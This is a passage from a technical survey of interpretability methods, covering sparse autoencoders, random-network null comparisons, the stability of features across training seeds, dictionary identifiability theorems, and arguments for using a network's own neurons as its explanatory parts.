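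*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a representation using linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. A similar limit on how much alignment maps can stretch their inputs could rule out those that work by magnifying a tiny difference until it changes the output.

### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues instead accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map is contrived, because the map gives real control over the network's output. But they hold that some true claims of this kind explain little. A good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. For example, a child who has learned to compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces by computing L and R should also manage pairs of arrows without learning a new method. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models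 would handle variations of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

The experiment with new names tested generalization, and it distinguished the trained model from the random one. Requiring the map to generalize avoids setting an arbitrary limit on its form, but the result depends on which new cases one tries. The maps in *Parasite Features* also worked on test examples not used in training, and the circuit with the unused D₁ passes on every possible input.

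Two other papers refine the test. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) tries swaps in both directions between all pairs of sampled inputs and links two inputs if both swaps succeed. The resulting graph can show where an alignment fails, which a single average hides. But a misleading map that succeeds on every pair would still look perfect. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under intervention doesn't establish where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. To establish that, it uses a stricter definition, in which each of these variables corresponds to a separate block of the network's own variables.

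Once a claim includes a location, we can test it without the map by changing that part of the network directly. If the circuit with D₁ and D₂ used D₁ as its L, fixing D₁ at "yes" would make it answer wrongly whenever x₁ and x₂ differ, which is half of all inputs. But it still answers them all correctly.

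## Do sparse, readable features show what a trained network has learned?

The tests in the previous section require a candidate algorithm, but nobody has one for most of what a language model does. Researchers therefore often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to learn the parts from the model's activations. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list it has learned. Researchers call a direction a feature when they take it to represent a property of the input, such as being in Arabic script.

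### More features than neurons

Single neurons are often hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with 512 neurons and found one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

One possible cause is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small ReLU networks. Superposition requires that only a few features be active on each input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the condition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

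For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activations are (2, 0). Taking their dot product with each direction gives 2, −1 and −1, and a ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, which is correct. When the first two features are both active with strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the same calculation gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Both strengths are half what they should be, so this encoding works well only if the features rarely occur together.

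### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such features from the activations x:

1. The encoder computes a strength for every feature on the list, fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ).
2. The decoder adds up the features' directions dᵢ, weighted by these strengths, to get the reconstruction x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.
3. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ small. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active.

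A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

Bricken and colleagues focused on 4,096 features learned from 8 billion activations. Some responded to DNA sequences, Arabic script or base64, a way of writing computer files as text. Replacing the neurons' activations with a reconstruction built from the features preserved 79% of the neurons' contribution to the model's predictions.

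### Why good reconstruction is weak evidence

If the list contained a separate direction for every activation pattern in the dataset, a single active feature could reconstruct each pattern perfectly. Such a list would be a lookup table again, and it would work equally well for random numbers.

Shorter lists have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the activations are bell-curve noise in 2,304 dimensions. Any 160 directions fixed in advance capture about 7% of the variance. But if we pick the 160 best-matching directions for each activation from a list of 73,728 random ones, and weight them well, we capture about 40%, even though neither the activations nor the list contains any pattern to discover.

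Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether good reconstruction means that an autoencoder has found the right features. They made artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, each a random direction, with about 20 active at a time. They then gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%.

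The two figures are compatible because common features dominate the variance. In this dataset, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, so an autoencoder can miss nearly all the rare ones with little loss of explained variance. Autoencoders can also miss features when all are equally common. In that test, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while another type, BatchTopK, recovered three out of 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance.

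### Readable features in untrained networks

Researchers have no list of a real model's true features to check against, so they rely on indirect scores. In one popular automated test of interpretability, a language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A language model then uses that description to predict where else the feature is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a null comparison on this score. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each:

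- All weights replaced with random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
- The same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) at the model's input and output.
- The model as it was before training.
- A control with trained weights but a fresh random input vector for every occurrence of a token, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

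In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and the three untrained versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the trained and untrained versions. The smallest models showed a clearer gap in interpretability.

Heap and colleagues did find that trained and untrained models differ in how many distinct tokens activate a feature. They measured this by entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the untrained models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

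Heap and colleagues propose two causes for the similar scores. The first is that text is already sparse and random networks preserve that sparsity. If the input vector is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of feature strengths and the columns of D are directions, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, so the directions change but the same features are active. The second is that random networks make their inputs sparser. In small experiments, autoencoders could rebuild word vectors from fewer or weaker features after the vectors had passed through a random network, and the same was true of pure noise. They leave open which cause matters more.

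Descriptions of features in untrained models can be correct. If a feature is active exactly when the word "file" appears, then "responds to 'file'" is true. But this description reflects the text and the network's tendency to give the same word similar activations, which requires no training.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used a different null comparison. They kept the trained language model and restricted what the autoencoder could learn, in three ways:

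- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and fixed, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and fixed, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which is an angle of about 37 degrees.

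They report that such baselines come close to fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Sparse probing tests whether a single feature can identify a property such as a text's language or a person's profession. Causal editing copies feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still links it to the French language.

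The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active at a time, on the model Gemma-2-2B.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every measure. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one. Across 30 comparisons in two language models, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

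The frozen decoder is also a weak baseline for the interpretability and probing tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scrambled the decoder of a trained autoencoder so that each feature had the wrong direction. The interpretability score stayed at 0.79, and the probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857. Both tests depend only on when features are active, which the encoder determines, and the frozen-decoder baseline has a fully trained encoder. The frozen encoder is a fairer baseline, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 on interpretability.

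Editing depends on the decoder, and Chanin's scrambling cut a similar score from 0.70 to 0.29. The only baseline to match full training on editing was the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can still move well away from their random starting points. A direction made of 0.8 times its starting point plus 0.6 times some true feature satisfies the limit, and its cosine similarity with that feature is about 0.6. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31. Editing still scored 0.68, close to 0.72, so the editing test seems too easy. This may be partly because the test trains a selector to choose which features to copy, and a well-chosen group of features can produce the right edit even if no single feature stands for "country".

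When Chanin made an autoencoder's weights entirely random but kept the usual number of active features, it scored lower on interpretability (0.69 against 0.79), probing (0.74 against 0.86) and editing (0.29 against 0.70). Still, someone who saw its probing score without the comparison might take it for a mediocre but working autoencoder.

### Replies from defenders

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores rather than of sparse autoencoders, and many defenders agree that the scores are the problem. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of an early version of Heap and colleagues' paper, one commenter argues that single-token features account for the result. These features are the easiest to describe, and all the paper's examples from random models were of this kind. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled their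 model's weights in 2023, many of the resulting features also responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't make sense of the others.

This reply fits the entropy results, but entropy alone is a poor measure of abstractness. Heap and colleagues' noise control had consistently high entropy because its features responded to many unrelated tokens. A feature has to be both broad and describable to count as abstract, and the usual average scores don't measure that combination.

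Interventions provide stronger evidence. Bricken and colleagues held single features at a high value while the model generated text, and the text matched the features' descriptions. Their autoencoder was trained only on activations, not on the features' effects on the output, so its training didn't force this agreement. An untrained model couldn't pass the test, since its output is meaningless whichever feature is active. The test is also harder than the editing benchmark because it uses one feature at a time, with no trained selector.

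More data alone didn't remove the problem for Heap and colleagues, who got similar results with ten times as much text. Another response is to change what autoencoders are trained to do. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder on the inputs to a layer of neurons and another on its outputs. They penalized the derivatives of output features with respect to input features, so that each output feature would depend on few input features. With 32 features active on each side, each token has 1,024 such derivatives.

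Far fewer of these derivatives were large in a trained Pythia model than in a version with random weights. Ordinary autoencoders showed a smaller difference in the same direction, so the penalty didn't create the whole difference. The derivatives also predicted the effects of larger changes. When Farnik and colleagues lowered an input feature by 1, the output feature changed by about the predicted amount in 97.7% of cases. Sparse connections between features therefore seem to result from training, whereas the interpretability scores of individual features often do not.

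Results from 2026 are mixed, but some methods of finding features do pass a null comparison. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) again found high interpretability scores on a random network, this time GPT-2, although retraining the autoencoder did not reproduce those features. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in a model's own coordinates, without an autoencoder. It tested for 175 features in each of three untrained models. In two of the models none reached the threshold, and in the third 11 did. A search without predefined features found one candidate in 600 attempts, and that candidate made no sense.

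### What a null comparison can establish

A null comparison shows only the effect of what it removes. Chanin's comparison uses a random autoencoder, which removes what the autoencoder learned. Removing what the language model learned would take a random network. Chanin's comparison therefore can't resolve Heap and colleagues' objection, because a trained autoencoder can beat a random one even on an untrained network.

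The comparison also has to be strict enough. If Heap and colleagues had used only their noise control, the trained model would have passed easily. But models with random weights also passed that test, so passing required only that the same word always gets the same input vector. The most useful control keeps as much of the original as possible, such as the text, the network's design and the size of its weights, and removes only the property being tested.

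A score that fails this test is not evidence of learning, but the features may still reflect learning that the score doesn't measure. The entropy results suggest that this is true of Pythia's features.

Passing a null test shows that the result depends on what the null removed, but not that a feature's description is right. A feature labelled "Arabic script" might disappear when the weights are randomized even if it actually responds to any text written from right to left. Testing it on Hebrew would distinguish these two descriptions. Passing also doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Testing that requires an intervention, such as removing the feature and checking whether the model gets worse at predicting Arabic text.

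## Must a decomposition come out the same when it is repeated?

A null comparison changes the network or the method, but a simpler check keeps both the same and repeats the analysis with a different random seed. If a sparse autoencoder trained with one seed finds a feature for Arabic script, one trained with another seed should find it too. Many features fail this check, and one reason can be shown with simple algebra.

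### The rotation problem

Put the activations in the columns of a matrix X, the feature directions in the columns of D, and the features' strengths in the columns of Z, so that X = DZ. Then for any invertible matrix R,

X = (DR)(R⁻¹Z).

The directions DR with the strengths R⁻¹Z reproduce X just as well as D and Z do. This is called the rotation problem, although R can also stretch and shear.

Sparsity can remove most of this freedom. Suppose a layer of two neurons produces the activations (2, 0), (3, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The table gives each activation's strengths along three pairs of directions.

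| Directions | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 2, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

All three pairs are valid, but only the pair (1, 0) and (1, 1) represents each activation with at most one non-zero strength. The activations lie on two lines through the origin, so any pair that does this must have one direction along each line. We can still swap or rescale the two directions, but neither change matters here.

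This depends on how the activations are distributed, though. If they were all on the first line, the other direction could be anything. If they were spread evenly over the plane, no pair of directions would give a sparse representation of them.

### When is a sparse code unique?

Sparse autoencoders usually have many more directions than neurons, so even when the directions are fixed, more than one set of strengths can produce the same activation. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), for example, the activation (3, 1) equals both 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) and 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1).

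In 2003, David Donoho and Michael Elad gave a condition that rules this out. The spark of D is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with non-zero weights, equals zero. If a code has fewer than spark/2 non-zero strengths, every other code for the same activation has more. To see why, suppose two different codes z and z′, each with at most k non-zero strengths, give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so k must be at least spark/2. In the example the spark is 3, so the condition covers only codes with a single active direction.

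Computing the spark of a large dictionary (the list of directions) is impractical, so Donoho and Elad also gave a bound that is easy to check. The coherence, μ, is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different directions. A code is the unique sparsest one if it has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active features (non-zero strengths). With 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, μ can't be lower than about 0.033, so the bound guarantees uniqueness for at most 15 active features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses dictionaries of this size with 40 active features.

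Sparse autoencoders also violate two assumptions of the theorem, that the directions are known and that the reconstruction is exact. Even a small error can make the choice of direction ambiguous. For example, the activation (1, 0.005) is equally close to the directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), so a tiny amount of noise can determine which one is chosen. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) acknowledge in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that sparse codes are generally unstable under noise, but prove that stable recovery is possible if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure.

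Other theorems cover dictionaries learned from data. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, gave conditions under which both the directions and the codes are unique, up to trivial changes. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended this to noisy data. For m directions with k active at a time, they prove that

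N = m(k − 1)·C(m, k) + m

suitably varied activations are enough, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k directions out of m. For 10 directions with 3 active, N is 2,410. For 4,096 directions with 40 active, it is more than 10¹⁰¹. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem can't vouch for any real autoencoder of that size. It also assumes that every activation really is a sparse sum of m fixed directions plus a small error, and nobody knows whether this is true of language models.

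### Independence alone identifies nothing

Statisticians had met the rotation problem long before in factor analysis, which explains measurements as weighted sums of hidden factors. If the factors are independent and follow bell curves with equal spread, their joint distribution is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Independent component analysis avoids this problem by assuming that the factors are independent and do not follow bell curves. For example, two independent numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which a large value of one coordinate forces the other to be small, so the coordinates are no longer independent. Only the original axes give independent coordinates, though their order and scale remain arbitrary.

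This works because the measurements are weighted sums. If they can be any smooth, reversible function of the parts, independence no longer helps. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain this with a construction that Georges Darmois published in 1952. Applied to people's heights and weights, it goes as follows:

1. Keep height as one part.
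2. Replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height.

At every height, the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so a person's height and percentile are independent. Together they give back the weight exactly. But we could also have kept weight and replaced height, or started from height plus twice the weight, and each choice would have given a different pair of independent parts. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, generalized the construction and proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the functions are unrestricted.

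This is a universal decomposition theorem for data. Since one can split any continuous distribution into independent parts, finding such parts is no evidence that they generated the data. Matching the parts' distributions to those of the true sources doesn't help either, because one can reshape each part separately to have any distribution.

Extra information can make the parts identifiable again. One option is to restrict the functions, for example by letting each part affect only a few of the measurements. Another is to use time. The percentile trick makes two signals independent of each other at the same moment, but one signal now usually still depends on the other a second ago. True independent sources are independent of each other in both cases, and under some technical conditions, requiring both is enough to identify them, up to their order and a separate rescaling of each.

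In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) allow any additional observed variable that changes the parts' distributions enough, with time as a special case. In the example, the additional variable could be the person's country. Percentiles calculated from the pooled data would usually not be independent of height within each country, so requiring independence in every country excludes most of the false solutions. They find the parts by training a network to distinguish real pairs, each made of a data point and its value of the additional variable, from pairs in which that value has been randomized.

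### Training twice

Sparse autoencoders rely on sparsity as their extra information. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether sparsity is enough to make the features repeat. They trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, and paired the features of two runs so that the pairs were as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner when matched by encoder weights as when matched by decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases (an angle of at most about 45 degrees).

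With 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. With 33,000 features on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and about 35% of one run's features had no match in any of eight other runs. The overlap fell when the dictionary had more features or when more of them were active at once, and it rose with longer training.

These figures are still far above chance. Llama 3 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, where even the best match among 131,000 random directions would usually have a similarity below 0.1. So the data constrain the features but don't determine all of them.

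A feature with a readable description may not reappear in another run. One feature in the Pythia autoencoder responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. The feature it was paired with in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words.

### What happens to the missing features?

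A feature that does not reappear in a second run may have been an accident of the first, or the second run may have described the same activations with different directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing these unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though only a quarter as many stable features were removed. The descriptions of unstable features also mentioned substrings more often than those of stable features (39% against 11%).

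The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied similar subspaces in different runs. An experiment with artificial data shows how this can happen. Of 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointed in generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but a feature from the plane had about a 25% chance of reappearing. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3 and many combinations give the same sum.

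The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. The unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space's dimension. A random direction has about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size, so knowing the subspace narrows down the features only modestly.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used statistics from a single run to predict which features would return in other runs. Given one stable and one unstable feature from Pythia-70m, their classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. Activation frequency alone gave 61%. The best single predictor was crowding, which gave 82% and is the average similarity between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. The test left out features that returned in some runs but not others, which probably made the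 task easier.

Lim and colleagues found that crowded features were more stable. They had expected them to be less stable, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to rotate. The crowded features were probably not just matching neighbours of their true counterparts by luck, since matched features were active on the same text, with a typical correlation of 0.90, compared with close to 0 for second-best matches. The result counts against a simple version of the subspace account, in which features are unstable because they have many close neighbours. It doesn't refute the account itself, since directions can share a subspace of several hundred dimensions without being close to one another.

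### Stability by construction

Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal autoencoders in 2025 as a remedy for instability. In the basic version, each feature direction has to be a weighted average of reference points, usually the centres of clusters in the activations. Repeated runs gave much more similar dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that this was because every run started from the same cluster centres. The dictionaries were identical before training began, so their similarity afterwards wasn't evidence that training on the data had made them converge.

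To test this, they started ordinary autoencoders from the same centres. On image data, the average distance between the dictionaries of two runs was 0.068, compared with 0.243 for archetypal autoencoders and 0.433 for ordinary ones with random starts. They also gave archetypal autoencoders random starts on Pythia-160M. After 50 million tokens, the distance between runs had fallen to about 0.35, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary autoencoders, so the restriction seemed to slow convergence.

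Their other criticism concerns cosine similarity, which measures angles from the origin. The points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. Activations often have a large average. For Pythia-160M, subtracting this average reduced the mean similarity between cluster centres from 0.36 to 0.002.

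Brzozowski and Chung tested archetypal autoencoders on one layer of one language model and on images of rabbits, with a single choice of settings, so the method may do better elsewhere. But their general point holds for any method, since fixing the random seed would make every autoencoder perfectly repeatable without making its features any more trustworthy.

### The same directions with different strengths

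Most of these studies compare directions, but Nelson and colleagues prove that even identical directions don't guarantee the same strengths. The two codes for (3, 1) above show how this can happen. They also prove that two autoencoders will have nearly the same directions and strengths under four conditions:

- The reconstruction error is very small.
- Directions that are active together, or on two different inputs, are close to perpendicular as a group.
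- Features occur in sufficiently varied combinations.
- The strengths within each combination vary enough.

They then changed the standard design to meet these conditions better, by allowing negative strengths, penalizing overlapping directions, and computing the strengths in several steps. On artificial data, they measured what share of the features active in either of two runs were active in both. This share rose from 11% with a standard TopK autoencoder to 99.7% with all three changes.

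Results were worse on real activations. On Pythia-160M, the standard design reached 40% and allowing negative strengths raised this to 63%, but all three changes together gave only 38%. That version had the lowest reconstruction error of the four tested, but its error was still 0.148, compared with 0.001 on the artificial data. The theorem guarantees little at that level of error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions.

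### How much should stability count?

Stability is not enough to make a decomposition an explanation. The Fourier transform of the eight digits of π gives the same eight coefficients every time, but they don't predict the ninth digit. The inner functions of the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem are even more stable, since they are the same for every function being decomposed.

A useful part should therefore reappear when the analysis is repeated but change when the network changes in a relevant way. The features in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* partly met this standard, because the share of stable features fell sharply when a random network replaced the trained GPT-2. A more stable decomposition can also be less accurate. In the same experiments, autoencoders with a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK autoencoders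 of similar sparsity.

Whether stability is necessary is more contested. Nelson and colleagues call it a bare minimum for finding a model's true mechanism, since two different candidates can't both be correct. But Paulo and Belrose regard an autoencoder's features as one of possibly several useful ways to divide up the activations. This is close to the pluralist view of Williams and colleagues.

Whether a decomposition must come out the same when it is repeated seems to depend on what is claimed for it. Instability is a serious problem for a claim to have listed every feature a model uses, perhaps to check that none concerns deception, because a run with another seed may produce a readable feature that the list lacks. Instability also undermines the claim that a model uses one particular direction rather than another in the same plane.

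A narrower claim about a single feature can hold even when the decomposition doesn't repeat. Suppose that removing one feature makes a model worse at citing court cases and leaves the rest of its behaviour unchanged. Anyone who has the feature can check this, even if no other run finds it, because only the effect of removing it has to be repeatable. Two different dictionaries can also both be useful if they make the same correct predictions about what the model will do. If they predict different outputs for the same change to the activations, at least one is wrong, and running the model will show which.

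## Are a network's own neurons and weights better parts than fitted ones?

A sparse autoencoder's features can change from run to run because training has to choose them. A network's own neurons stay the same however often anyone repeats the analysis. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron in a transformer adds its activation times one fixed vector to the model's running list of numbers for the current token. A layer of N neurons therefore adds

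m(x) = a₁(x)d₁ + a₂(x)d₂ + … + a_N(x)d_N,

where aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i on input x, and dᵢ is its fixed output vector.

This sum is exact for every network of this design, including one with random weights, so its exactness is not evidence that the neurons are meaningful. Their perfect stability is not evidence either, because it comes from not fitting anything.

### Privileged parts

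Neurons do have one advantage over an arbitrary basis. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1. The ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate the inputs by 45 degrees first, they become (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The network's design therefore singles out the neurons' own coordinates. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a basis privileged. The layer's output m(x) has no privileged basis, because no nonlinear function acts on its coordinates one at a time.

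Neurons are privileged, which is a reason to try them first, but an untrained network's neurons are equally privileged. A privileged part can also be too small to explain anything alone. For example, neither ReLU in the two-neuron formula for |x| computes the absolute value.

### A definition that excludes copies

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose a formal test for splitting a classifier into parts, each of which scores some of the classes. A classifier is decomposable in their sense if it has a split that meets three conditions:

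- **Fidelity:** on inputs near the boundary between two classes, the combined parts disagree with the original at most a share ε of the time.
- **Limited overlap:** for any two parts, the number of units they share, divided by the number that either uses, is at most γ.
- **Reduction:** each part leaves out at least a share η of the original's units.

The last two conditions exclude a "decomposition" into several copies of the whole network. Lee and colleagues set ε to 0.1, γ to 0.5 and η to 0.3. They made one part per class by learning which half of the neurons to keep, without changing any weights, and compared this with standard pruning methods. They approximated the boundary with the 20% of inputs on which the classifier's two highest scores were closest. The table gives results for a small BERT model that sorts texts into topics.

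| Task and method | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 topics, learned choice of neurons | 5% | 36% | Yes |
| 14 topics, pruning of single weights | 1% | 99% | No |
| 14 topics, pruning of whole neurons | 38% | 99% | No |
| 4 topics, learned choice of neurons | 21% | 40% | No |

Judged by fidelity alone, pruning single weights was the best method, but it kept nearly the same weights for all 14 topics.

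The successful split is less modular than it sounds. Two halves chosen at random share a quarter of all units and together use three quarters, so they overlap on a third of the units they use. The learned halves overlapped by up to 36%, which is no better than chance. They are unusual in giving the right answers with so little overlap. Two image classifiers failed on fidelity, and Lee and colleagues conclude that language models are decomposable but vision models are not. The support for this is thin, because the method succeeded on only one of two language tasks.

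The trivial sum of a layer's neurons would also meet these conditions, because the neurons don't overlap, each is a tiny part of the layer, and their sum is exact. An argument for using neurons as the parts therefore has to be based on what the individual neurons do.

### The case for neurons

Researchers largely stopped treating neurons as a network's basic parts because many seemed to respond to unrelated things, and superposition explained why. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata withdrew some of the best-known evidence for that explanation. In 2019 he and Chris Olah had found a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car feature spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of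 no other published circuit of this kind.

InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed hopeless, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to its design, and found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. In versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller models had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger models had several more specific neurons. Superposition would instead predict that a shortage of neurons forces unrelated things into the same neuron.

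A neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B can have positive or negative activations, and each sign is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of one idea. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

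Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. The second choice is difficult because people can find links even between random items, not just between ones like "diy" and "do it yourself". The estimate would be more convincing if raters had also judged random pairs of contexts without knowing which pairs were random.

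Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons, called experts. For each token in each layer, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

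They also grouped each neuron's uses into modes, according to which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

1. A judge model predicted from the description whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
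2. A model guessed the neuron's activation token by token, in the range where it fires strongly. Using the guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
3. Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two dissimilar prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represented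 related concepts.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with fitted features on a task in which Llama 3.1 8B chooses "is" or "are" after subjects such as "The parents". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones, and replaced all the others with their average activations. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, counting the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two. With about 200, the circuit alone did nearly as well as the whole model, and removing it eliminated nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller, so on this task fitting a dictionary brought no benefit to offset its reconstruction error.

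Earlier studies found neurons much worse than fitted parts, partly because they used the coordinates of the layer's output m(x). Circuits built from these coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits built from activations, as one would expect if the privileged basis matters.

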